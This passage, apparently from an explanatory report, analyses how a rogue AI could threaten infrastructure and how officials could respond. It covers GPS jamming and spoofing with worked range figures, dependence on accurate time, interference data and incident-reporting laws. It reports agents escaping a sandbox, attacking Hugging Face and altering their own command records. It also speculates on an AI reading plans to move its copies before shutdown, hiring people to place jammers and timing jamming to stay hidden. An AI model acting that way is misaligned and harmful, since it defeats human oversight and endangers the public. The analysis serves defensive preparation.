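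With *digital signatures*, three centres are enough. A signature is a number that the sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it, but only someone with the key can produce it. If West is compromised, it can no longer invent an order from North, because it can't forge North's signature. If North is compromised and sends contradictory orders, East and West can show each other the signed copies. Both then know that North can't be trusted and do whatever they agreed beforehand for that case.

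Signatures leave several problems unsolved:

- They prove that somebody had the key, which may be a thief. An AI that takes over North's computer can sign orders as North. If it steals East's key as well, two of the three centres are effectively dishonest.
- They help the centres agree, but the decision can still be bad. If a compromised North sends everybody the same signed order to disconnect hospitals, the honest centres will all obey.
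- They don't make messages arrive. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that if nobody knows in advance how long a message may take, $3f+1$ participants are necessary even with signatures.

The formula counts all compromised participants, whatever the cause. Seven centres can tolerate two separate break-ins, but if all seven use the same control software, a single flaw might let an AI into all of them. So a country would get more protection from four centres with different suppliers than from ten with the same one.

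Much of the equipment that would need to use digital signatures was built without support for them. Many older industrial controllers will carry out any correctly formatted command that reaches them, whoever sent it.

### How much would an AI gain by reading human plans?

Some people argue that a rogue AI would have a decisive advantage in a conflict if it could read officials' messages and they could not read its own. Suppose officials decide at 18:00 to shut down three data centres at midnight. If the AI reads the order, it has six hours to move its copies out of them. Otherwise, it has to be ready at all times for a shutdown anywhere, which takes far more computing power and is more likely to attract attention.

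Salt Typhoon shows that the first step is possible. According to the trade outlet Total Telecom, the FBI has said the group targeted more than 600 organisations in over 80 countries. Human spies have to choose whom to listen to, but an AI could read nearly everything it collected. So an AI at least as capable as that group could plausibly learn a lot from ordinary phone calls, texts and emails.

*End-to-end encryption* makes eavesdropping much harder. An app that uses it scrambles each message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the receiver's, so even an AI that controlled every carrier in the country couldn't read the contents. It would usually still see that two devices were communicating, and when, which can be revealing in itself. If a grid operator, a cloud company and a national cyber agency suddenly all start calling one another at three in the morning, somebody has probably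 noticed a problem.

To read encrypted messages, the AI would have to get into a phone, computer or account at one end. People have done this without breaking any encryption. In March 2026, the FBI and CISA said that hackers tied to Russian intelligence had taken over thousands of accounts on apps such as Signal, mostly by posing as the app's security staff (Reuters' *Cyber actors linked to Russia targeting users of messaging apps, FBI says* (2026)). The targets included current and former American officials and military personnel. An intruder with such an account can read the victim's messages and send new ones in the victim's name, according to The Record. By June, the hackers were after the keys that unlock backups, which would give them old messages too (Paganini's *New FBI Alert* (2026)).

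The AI needs only one such account in each group. If each member of a group has a 5 per cent chance of using a compromised device (an invented figure), and the chances are independent, the probability that a group of $n$ people has a leak is

$$1-0.95^n$$

For six people this is about 26 per cent, and for 30 people about 79 per cent. A small group can reasonably hope to keep a secret on encrypted phones. The RAND players wanted to coordinate with companies, allies and civil society, which would involve hundreds or thousands of people, and they should assume that the AI would be reading their messages.

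Governments also have classified networks, separate from the public internet. These protect the discussion, but much less of the action that follows. The CSIS essay points out that private companies own most American infrastructure. Most utilities have no classified terminal, so someone will eventually have to tell a small-town waterworks what to do, probably by phone. A utility's private network may not be separate either, since the attackers in Poland moved between sites through one. Meeting in person is the most reliable protection against eavesdropping. Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre where agencies could work together, but they would still need another channel to reach everyone outside it.

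The advantage may also be less one-sided than this argument implies. An AI spread over many computers has to coordinate its copies, and defenders can intercept or block their messages too, as OpenAI could have done with its agents' message board. The proof about East and West applies to software as well as people. Copies of one model have an advantage in that they are likely to make the same choice from the same information without discussing it, but they still need to receive that information.

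An AI that has read a plan may still be unable to stop it, depending on the plan. A secret raid on three data centres fails if the AI learns of it in time to move elsewhere. But if a utility plans to have its crews disconnect the control network and run the pumps by hand whenever two independent alarms go off, the AI gains little from knowing this, because it can't reconnect the network. It could still try to attack before the crews arrive, or avoid setting off the second alarm.

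## What does radio jamming do, and could an AI bring it about?

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver is tuned to, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the signal. *Spoofing* means transmitting a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Both can affect any radio system, but satellite navigation is especially exposed because its signals are so weak when they reach the ground. GPS is the American system. Europe, Russia and China run similar ones, and engineers call them all GNSS.

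### Why GPS is easy to drown out

Engineers measure radio power in dBm, a scale on which 0 is a thousandth of a watt and each increase of 10 multiplies the power by ten. The American government guarantees that a GPS signal will reach the ground with at least −128.5 dBm, or about 0.00000000000000014 watts, according to Electronic Cats' *RFSAM-GNSS-SP-01*, a guide to testing radio equipment. The integration manual for one GPS receiver, *ZED-F9K*, puts the background noise at −111 dBm, which is more than 50 times stronger than that signal.

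The receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known code of 1,023 steps every millisecond. The receiver compares what it receives with its own copy of the code and adds up the matches. This strengthens the signal about a thousandfold relative to the noise, because the noise mostly cancels in the sum.

A 1-watt transmitter (30 dBm) can overwhelm this. In free space, with nothing in the way, the power received from a distance of $d$ kilometres at a frequency of $f$ megahertz is

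$$P = 30 - \left(32.4 + 20\log_{10} d + 20\log_{10} f\right)$$

At the GPS frequency of 1,575 megahertz, the jammer's signal arrives at about −86 dBm from 10 km away. This is 42 decibels above the GPS signal, or about 16,000 times stronger. The code reduces the jammer's advantage about a thousandfold, which still leaves it 16 times stronger than GPS. Receivers can gain a little more by averaging for longer, but an ordinary one would probably lose the satellite. At 100 km, the same jammer would be only about 160 times stronger than GPS, which the code can overcome.

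Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth usually shorten a jammer's reach. If the jammer and the receiving antenna are both 10 metres above flat ground, the Earth blocks the direct path between them beyond about 26 km. An airliner at 10,000 metres can pick up the same jammer from more than 400 km away, so figures from airlines overstate the range at which a jammer would affect a phone mast. Special antennas can also reject signals from the jammer's direction. An antenna that weakened the jammer's signal a thousandfold would reduce its advantage from 16,000 to 16, and the receiver would work normally.

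Ordinary two-way radio is harder to jam because its signals are much stronger. If the jammer and the genuine transmitter have powers $P_J$ and $P_S$ and are at distances $d_J$ and $d_S$ from the receiver, the ratio of jamming to signal in free space is

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

Suppose a repair crew is listening to a 25-watt base station 10 km away. A 1-watt jammer 1 km from the crew would reach them with a signal four times as strong as the base station's. At 5 km, the jammer's signal would be only about a sixth as strong as the base station's, and the crew would probably still hear their instructions. Silencing crews across a region would therefore take many small jammers or a few very powerful ones. Radio noise does not affect messages in a fibre-optic cable.

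Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, explains that pilots usually notice jamming immediately because their equipment stops receiving. With spoofing, the equipment may show a false position without any warning. A receiver can detect spoofing better if it measures both the total radio power and the quality of the satellite signals.

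| Total radio power | Quality of satellite signals | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Good | Nothing is wrong |
| High | Poor | Jamming |
| High | Good | Spoofing |
| Normal or low | Poor | Something is blocking the antenna, or a cable has failed |

Using several countries' satellites gives a receiver only limited protection. The Polish government's *When GPS lies* (2026) notes that interference typically affects all the systems at once. GPSPATRON's *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* reports that every major episode recorded from a ship in the Baltic combined false GPS signals with jamming of the Russian, European and Chinese systems, so a receiver there would have been unable to check GPS against the others. GPSPATRON makes interference detectors, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its earlier study from land had found only simple jamming.

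### What happens when clocks lose GPS

GPS is also the main way infrastructure operators get accurate time. Each satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock, and a cheap receiver can use it to keep a local clock within a microsecond (µs, a millionth of a second) of official time. According to CISA's *Technical Level Resilient Timing Overview* (2023), many organisations do not know that they depend on accurate time, or where they get it.

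Phone networks depend most on accurate time. In many of them, masts alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency. If one mast's clock is wrong, it transmits while its neighbour is receiving and in effect jams it. *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021), a study for the US standards agency NIST, gives timing tolerances of about 1 to 10 µs, depending on the type of network.

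Power grids need it for *phasor measurement units*, instruments that record the exact timing of the alternating voltage up to 120 times a second. Engineers compare readings from distant places to see how power is flowing and whether the grid is becoming unstable. The standard allows an error of 1 per cent, which the instrument reaches if its timing is off by 0.573 degrees of a cycle. At 60 hertz, a cycle lasts 16,667 µs, so the limit is

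$$\frac{0.573}{360}\times 16{,}667 \approx 26.5\ \mu\text{s}$$

Other things also cause errors, so the standard recommends a clock at least ten times better than this.

A clock that loses GPS goes into *holdover*, meaning it keeps running on its own and slowly drifts. If it runs fast or slow by a constant fraction $y$, its error after a time $T$ is $yT$. The table shows how long two clocks would stay accurate enough. The first has a rate that is off by one part in ten billion, typical of an inexpensive rubidium atomic clock. The second is an ordinary quartz crystal with a rate that is off by one part in a million.

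| Equipment | Tolerance | Rubidium clock | Ordinary quartz clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest phone networks | 1 µs | 2.8 hours | 1 second |
| Phasor measurement unit, 1 per cent error | 26.5 µs | 3 days | 27 seconds |
| Event recorder at a substation | 2,000 µs | 7½ months | 33 minutes |

Good equipment keeps better time after losing GPS, because it measures its clock's drift while GPS is working and continues to correct for it afterwards. Lombardi describes a rubidium clock that stayed within 1 µs for about 73 hours after its antenna was disconnected, and was off by about 5 µs after 110 hours. A caesium clock was within 0.3 µs after eight months, but caesium clocks are too large and expensive to install widely. One older phone standard requires a mast to stay within 10 µs for only eight hours.

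Suppose a jammer starts at midnight and keeps going. For the first few hours, phones work normally, and the only sign may be a maintenance alert that some clocks have lost their satellite signal. By morning, masts with cheaper clocks are interfering with their neighbours, and calls start to drop. Over the next few days, phasor readings from different substations fall out of sync, so an engineer who sees a change in the angle between two substations can't tell whether the grid has changed or a clock has drifted. She would probably want to phone the other substation to check, but the jamming may have made calls unreliable.

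The logs then become unreliable too. Suppose a breaker at one substation opens and causes a second breaker elsewhere to open 20 milliseconds later. If the clock used to log the second event is 50 milliseconds behind, the logs show the events in reverse, and investigators may look for the cause in the wrong place. Lombardi reports that after the North American blackout of August 2003, investigators had to sort thousands of records into order by hand because many recorders were not synchronised. In an AI attack, the same problem could prevent investigators from telling whether a suspicious login came before or after a command.

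Spoofing can do the damage immediately, because the clock follows the false time instead of going into holdover. An error of one millisecond shifts a phasor reading at 60 hertz by 21.6 degrees. On a line that can carry at most 1,000 megawatts, a true angle of 10 degrees between the ends means a flow of about 174 megawatts. If the false time made the angle look like 31.6 degrees, the flow would appear to be 524 megawatts. Ordinary meters would show the real flow, so a careful operator could catch this error unless an intruder had also falsified the meter readings.

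Losing GPS would harm phone networks much more than the grid. Lombardi cites an estimate from the research institute RTI International that a 30-day loss would cost American telecommunications between $5.5 billion and $14.2 billion, and the power sector between $212 million and $338 million. In a passage reproduced in RNT Foundation's *The impact of a long lasting, widespread GPS outage* (2021), he calls the probable effect on mobile networks "staggering". An industry task force concluded in 2017 that GPS disruptions complicate grid operations but do not "kill" them. That conclusion is old, and would be less true of any utility that has since built automatic controls around phasor readings. It also covers only the loss of GPS by itself, whereas an operator dealing with an intruder would need good phasor data and working phones more than usual.

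### How common interference is now

Airline data give the best picture over several years, because aircraft record the loss of GPS automatically.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

These IATA figures show that the rate doubled in four years but barely rose in the last one. Aviacionaldia's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) gives larger increases since 2023, of 67 per cent in reported jamming and 193 per cent in spoofing. Pilots and airlines may have become more likely to report interference, which would explain some of the difference. Spoofing may also be growing much faster than jamming, and a count of lost signals would miss cases where a receiver accepted a false signal.

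Most interference comes from armed forces, according to IATA, and the worst areas include the Baltic, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in April 2026 that suspected spoofing had affected more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March. The problem has also spread well beyond war zones. Indian airlines reported 1,951 cases in the two years to November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a significant increase in interference since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

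Even within the Baltic, the trend depends on where one measures. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 disruptions in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Nozare.lv, *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%*, 2026). In Gdańsk, on the Polish coast, the National Institute of Telecommunications by contrast found a drastic increase since the start of the year, with major disruption on 63 per cent of days in the first half of August 2026 (Parsonson, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast*, 2026). The institute's station is on the ground, so its figures are more relevant to phone masts and substations than airline data are. The institute blames electronic warfare systems in the Baltic region (Galka Reczko, *Phones, drones and ships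 running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland*, 2026).

The published counts probably miss a lot of interference at ground level. Inside GNSS's *Kaliningrad Jamming and Spoofing Up Close* describes offshore wind crews who stopped work and container ports that left equipment idle until the signals recovered. Many of the affected companies had reasons not to report the interference.

### Finding the transmitter

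A jammer has to transmit to work, so investigators can look for the source of the noise. With several receivers, they can compare the direction, strength or arrival time of the noise at each one. Over the sea, where there are few receivers, they can use passing aircraft.

Suppose aircraft over one spot lose GPS above 3,000 metres but not below 2,000. The curve of the Earth probably blocks the jammer's signal from reaching the lower ones. If the jammer is on a ship's mast 20 metres up, it must be between about 200 and 245 km away, somewhere in a ring around that spot. Aircraft over other places give other rings, and the jammer should be where the rings overlap.

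Analysts tried to find the source of strong interference around Stockholm in November 2026. HEXBIRD's *GPS jamming reached Stockholm on 21 and 22 November 2026 (visual brief)* combines altitude cut-offs, maps of overlapping areas and satellite radar images, which can show ships that have switched off their tracking signal. An analyst concluded that the jamming over Stockholm came from such a ship, according to Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026).

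Finding a ship doesn't establish who gave the order. A Danish naval officer mainly suspected Russia. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause, such as a solar storm, but would not blame a foreign state without specific evidence. The interference came on the same weekend as a drone attack on a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland. The attack may explain the interference, or the timing may be a coincidence.

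In another case that month, 140 passenger flights over the North Sea lost GPS within 19 minutes. An expert named a Russian warship, but the technical data could not link the ship to the interference (Wallenrud (2026), in *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön*). Short bursts like this are especially hard to trace because the jammer may stop transmitting before anyone starts looking for it.

### Where an AI would get transmitters

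None of these reports links the interference to an AI. Software can't produce radio noise by itself, so an AI would have to control equipment that can transmit on the right frequency, at enough power and in the right place.

Phones and masts are the most plentiful transmitters an AI could hijack, but manufacturers build them for particular frequencies, so they would generally make poor GPS jammers. A mast can interfere with phone calls, since it already transmits on the frequencies that phones use. But an AI that controlled the mast could more easily stop it from carrying calls, and that would look more like a fault.

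Researchers at CR14, an Estonian cyber security centre, warn that AI systems could soon be able to hijack satellites and make them collide, according to *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*. But hijacked satellites would be poor jammers. By the formula above, a 1-watt signal from 500 km overhead would be only about six times stronger than GPS at the ground, and still weaker than a receiver's own noise. A satellite would need a much more powerful transmitter that could use GPS frequencies, and most commercial operators have no reason to install one.

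Robots and drones could carry jammers into position, but an AI would first need control of the machines and someone to fit the jammers to them. Paying people to place the jammers may be easier. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) notes that jamming devices are now small and widely available. People could place a few around a city without knowing what the devices did or that an AI had hired them. The agents in the UK institute's test created fake identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, so it's plausible that an AI could pose as an employer, though nobody has shown one organising something like this.

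The most powerful jammers belong to armed forces. An AI that controlled them could jam far more than one with a few hired helpers, but it would first have to break through military defences, unless a military had already connected it to the jammers.

### What an AI could do with satellites alone

An AI could do more in space than jam signals. Suppose an AI much more capable than people gained control of several hundred commercial satellites owned by ten or more companies, but no hardened military satellites and nothing on the ground. It could cut off satellite internet, replace television broadcasts, and combine pictures and radio signals from orbit to track what governments were doing. It might also try to interfere with GPS time to disrupt phones and markets.

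This would cause wide disruption but probably not lasting control. Less than 5 per cent of the world's communications go by satellite, and most of the rest travels through cables that satellites can't affect. Once the attack became obvious, engineers could switch off or repair the ground stations that the AI was using. Governments could also destroy some satellites, and an AI with nothing on the ground could not replace them. So the AI would get weaker each day while its opponents recovered.

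The claim about GPS time is the least convincing part of this scenario, because the US military runs GPS separately and controlling a communications satellite doesn't let an AI alter it. Satellites carry a small share of traffic on average, but ships, aircraft, some island states and many remote sites rely on them heavily. The Viasat attack, for example, cut the satellite links to Enercon's wind turbines.

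Temporary disruption could still be enough for an AI that had also got into systems on the ground. If operators have fifteen minutes to stop a grid failure, losing contact with a remote substation for an hour would use up all their warning time, even if every satellite were working again the next day.

### Jamming as a warning sign

An AI can quietly read officials' messages for months. If it starts jamming, any suitable receiver in range can detect the noise, and investigators can begin looking for the source. An AI would therefore have good reason to avoid jamming until it no longer needed secrecy, probably close to the moment of attack. Jamming would be an easy warning to detect, but it would leave little time to respond and would make responding harder.

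Jamming by hired helpers might come earlier, since somebody would probably have to test the devices. Police can also find and unplug a device that an AI controls without first establishing who or what was behind it. This works best against a few transmitters in fixed places and worst against many small ones that transmit in turn.

A jamming alert should worry officials less in places where jamming is common. Suppose the chance that an AI campaign is under way on a given day is 1 in 1,000, and that such a campaign would certainly include jamming. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is generous. In a town where other jamming occurs on one day in 1,000, an alert raises the chance of a campaign to about 1 in 2. In Gdańsk, where major disruption occurred on 63 per cent of days, the same alert raises it only to about 1 in 630. Operators around the Baltic would be right to treat most jamming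 as the usual military interference, which would make jamming by an AI harder to recognise there.

Whoever receives a jamming alert could learn more from it by checking how the jamming differs from the usual pattern. Military jamming near the Baltic tends to affect large areas and all satellite systems, so jamming that covered only the streets around one control centre, or only the repair crews' radio channel, would stand out. It would be even more worrying if it began within minutes of an unexplained login at the affected utility.

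Jamming can also produce misleading clusters of alarms. If 40 substations lose GPS in the same hour, their clocks may all raise alerts, and software that compares readings between sites may report errors at each one. An analyst should count these as a single sign, as with alarms from one faulty update. Radio receivers measuring noise on the GPS frequency at each site would show her that the alarms had one cause, though she would still have to find out who was transmitting.

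## Who has to warn whom, and how quickly?

Different organisations would notice a jammed radio channel, an odd login at a waterworks and an unexplained cloud account. Somebody can connect the three only if each organisation passes on what it saw. Laws in America and Europe set deadlines of one hour to 15 days for such reports, but these laws don't cover some of the most useful warnings.

### An AI developer that has lost an agent

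If an engineer at an AI company in California found that an agent had left its test environment and was running on rented servers elsewhere, she would tell her managers first. The reporting laws set no deadline for that step. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board eight days after on-call staff identified it.

The company may then have to tell the state. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The text of the law, on the legal site CounselStack, defines four kinds of incident:

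- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

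All of these except deception require that harm has already happened. The engineer has found an AI loose on the internet, but SB 53 does not require a report unless the AI also deceived the company.

Under the law's reporting section, also on CounselStack, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the event must already meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule, read literally, may not cover an escaped agent that is about to cause a blackout but has not yet hurt anyone.

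KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is less clear, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack. Some of the agents altered the records of their own commands, which a lawyer could argue was reportable deception. OpenAI did contact law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, according to a company statement that KQED cites.

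In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the number is right, state officials apparently learned of most of these incidents through an investigation afterwards, which was too late for early warning.

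New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the deadline to 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, shows that the Act's definitions are close to California's, so New York will learn sooner about much the same narrow set of events. Large developers must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement may be more useful for early warning, because the summaries could reach officials before anything has gone wrong.

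A bill proposed in Congress in July 2026, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control of a model, whether or not it hurts anyone. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). At present, California's Office of Emergency Services may forward a developer's report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and the law sets no time limit. That report needs to contain little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

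### A cloud provider with a strange customer

The escaped agent in this example is running on a cloud company's servers, so that company may be the next to notice. Banks have to report suspicious payments to the US Treasury, usually within 30 days, but cloud companies have no general duty of this kind. If a cloud company finds an account that nobody can explain, it will probably close it for breaking its terms and tell no one. The agent can then open another account elsewhere.

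American law lets a provider give customers' messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. An account the provider can't explain would rarely look like such an emergency.

Companies also share technical signs of attacks under a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that in November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators, citing threats from AI, urged Congress to renew the law for another ten years. Without its protection, a company's lawyers would have more reason to advise against sharing.

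NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity law for essential services, requires cloud companies to report significant incidents, mostly those that disrupt their own service or do considerable damage to others. If a customer pays its bills and uses the servers without drawing attention, the company probably has nothing to report until that customer causes such harm.

### A utility with an intruder

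A utility's duties depend on what it supplies. Operators of the more important parts of the North American grid have the shortest deadline of anyone discussed here. The grid's own reliability standard requires them to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA, the US cyber agency, within one hour of determining that a reportable cyber incident has occurred. They have until the end of the next day to report an attempted break-in.

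A waterworks generally has no such duty. Congress passed CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022 to fix this. It would require organisations in the critical sectors it covers to report an incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Mascellino adds that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, which is true of CISA's general rules but leaves out the grid standard.

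Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident. The few people trying to get the intruder out may also have to write these reports. Many commenters on CISA's proposed rule asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork, and they had a reasonable case.

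### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | AI developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | AI developer tells a new state office | 72 hours; 24 hours to police or a safety agency if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
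| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Maker of a high-risk AI system tells a national regulator | 15 days; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for AI in utilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Maker of a leading general-purpose model tells the EU's AI Office | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cyber breach | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
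| EU's NIS2 directive | Utilities, cloud companies and others tell a national cyber team or regulator | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller report | In force through national laws, some of them passed late |
| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure companies tell CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Not in force; final rule under White House review on 10 November |
| US grid standard | Grid operators tell the industry centre and CISA | 1 hour; end of the next day for attempts | In force |

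The deadline in the EU's AI Act applies to systems in listed high-risk uses, which include safety components in the supply of water and electricity. The EU's Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic make. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that a developer may show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code or in some other way.

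Both set a two-day limit for reporting disruption to infrastructure, but the disruption must be "serious and irreversible", so the two days begin only after the harm has occurred. Even a large blackout might not qualify. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, engineers restored it within 16 hours, and an AI company could argue that such a short disruption was reversible.

NIS2 fits the problem better because it separates a quick warning from a full account. Within 24 hours, the victim only has to report that a significant incident has happened, whether it suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries might be affected. The authority should then reply with initial feedback, if possible within another 24 hours, which helps a small utility that has never dealt with an intruder.

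### How the deadlines compare with the attacks

If the law had required a report within 72 hours of the on-call staff's discovery at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. With a 15-day limit, it would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began.

A three-day deadline would have been fast enough, but nobody had been hurt by 27 June, so California and New York law would most likely not have required a report. For slow cases like this one, changing the definition of an incident would help more than shortening the deadline.

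The same is roughly true of the invented example from the beginning, in which an AI rents servers on day one and can cause a blackout on day nine. Detecting and verifying the strange account took 84 hours. If the cloud company then waited the full 72 hours to report it, and officials needed 36 more to decide and act, the response would finish after 192 hours, a day before the harm. If the company waited 15 days instead, the response would come more than a week too late.

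None of the reporting deadlines is short enough to help once an intruder reaches control equipment. The AI models in the Booz Allen laboratory took 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to the industrial control network. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, the turbine stopped about an hour and a half after the attackers came back. A one-hour rule would not have helped there, because the hour starts only when the operator determines that an attack has occurred, and this operator thought a contractor had made a mistake.

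None of the rules in the table limits how long an organisation may take to notice an intrusion. They were written largely to let regulators hold companies to account, or to help an agency spot a campaign that unfolds over weeks. They can still protect the next victim, since "one organization's detection is another's protection", as Chris Butera of CISA says in a quote reported by Mascellino.

Deadlines are upper limits, and a company can report sooner. Hugging Face published its account three days after shutting the agents out, and had already gone to the police. But a company may treat the legal limit as the normal time to report, particularly once lawyers are involved.

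### Who would take charge?

AI developers and infrastructure operators report to different bodies. In California, an AI developer reports to a state disaster agency, while a grid operator reports to an industry centre and CISA. In Europe, developers report to the AI Office and utilities report to national cyber teams. The reporting rules above do not guarantee that one official will see both reports on the same day.

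CISA coordinates the national response to a major cyberattack on the United States through the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an informal forum of several agencies that meets in such emergencies. But according to the CSIS essay on surviving a large AI cyberattack, CISA has no clear power to direct other parts of the government. If the Department of Energy wanted a data centre kept running to avoid unbalancing the grid and the FBI wanted it shut down, CISA could call a meeting but not settle the dispute.

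Andrew Faulhaber wants a lead agency with more authority, and an operations centre staffed by CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and local governments. He notes that private companies own most of the infrastructure and are mostly not required to cooperate with the government. More authority over federal agencies would therefore solve only part of the problem.

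The power grid is an exception. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order utilities to take protective measures, without consulting them first if there is no time. This is the closest American law comes to an emergency power against an AI seizing infrastructure. But the law refers to a "malicious act" using electronic communication, and officials might lose time debating whether an AI that nobody directed can act maliciously.

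CISA has also been short of staff. In September 2026 it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies and was setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). New staff will need time before they can help much in a crisis.

The federal government depends even more on goodwill when the warning comes from an AI company. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security, found that voluntary arrangements for AI labs to share information with the government already faced hurdles. They expected these arrangements to become less adequate as labs had more to lose by being open. They recommended preparing a plan for mandatory sharing in case voluntary sharing failed, and including AI companies in the revision of CISA's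 incident playbooks. Otherwise, responders who don't know anyone at an AI lab would have to find a contact during the emergency.

Europe has a similar gap in authority, with more governments involved. NIS2 requires each member state to name an authority for managing large cyber crises, and a network called EU-CyCLONe links these authorities. The network helps them develop a shared understanding of events and prepare joint decisions, but it cannot order a government or a utility to do anything.

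### When does a problem become a national crisis?

Somebody with authority also has to decide that the situation calls for it. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila studied this in exercises where senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three of them, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 officials each.

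The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional leading AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second of two turns, an equally capable competitor appeared that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first turn, but that no longer solved the problem in the second.

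Participants struggled to say when the attacks had gone from a routine matter for police and security staff to a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Suppose there are 5 serious attacks in the first week and the number doubles every week (invented figures). No week looks very different from the one before, so it is hard to say when the crisis began, but a cabinet that starts debating at 40 attacks a week and takes a week to decide will be dealing with 80.

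The officials had other reasons to hesitate. Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They had no independent way to evaluate the model, so they relied on its developer's possibly biased assessment. They also had no baseline review of which critical systems were most exposed to AI attacks, so they could not decide which to protect first. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

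These exercises are better evidence about officials' decisions than RAND's Robot Insurgency game, in which only about a third of the players had worked in government. But the exercises concerned criminals misusing an AI, so the officials knew from the start which model was involved and that people were behind the attacks. If they found it hard to recognise a crisis with that much information, officials facing an unexplained string of faults would probably find it harder.

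The participants' main request was for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. RAND had identified the same gap a year earlier. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among AI companies' safety frameworks on how to escalate. They proposed the following steps:

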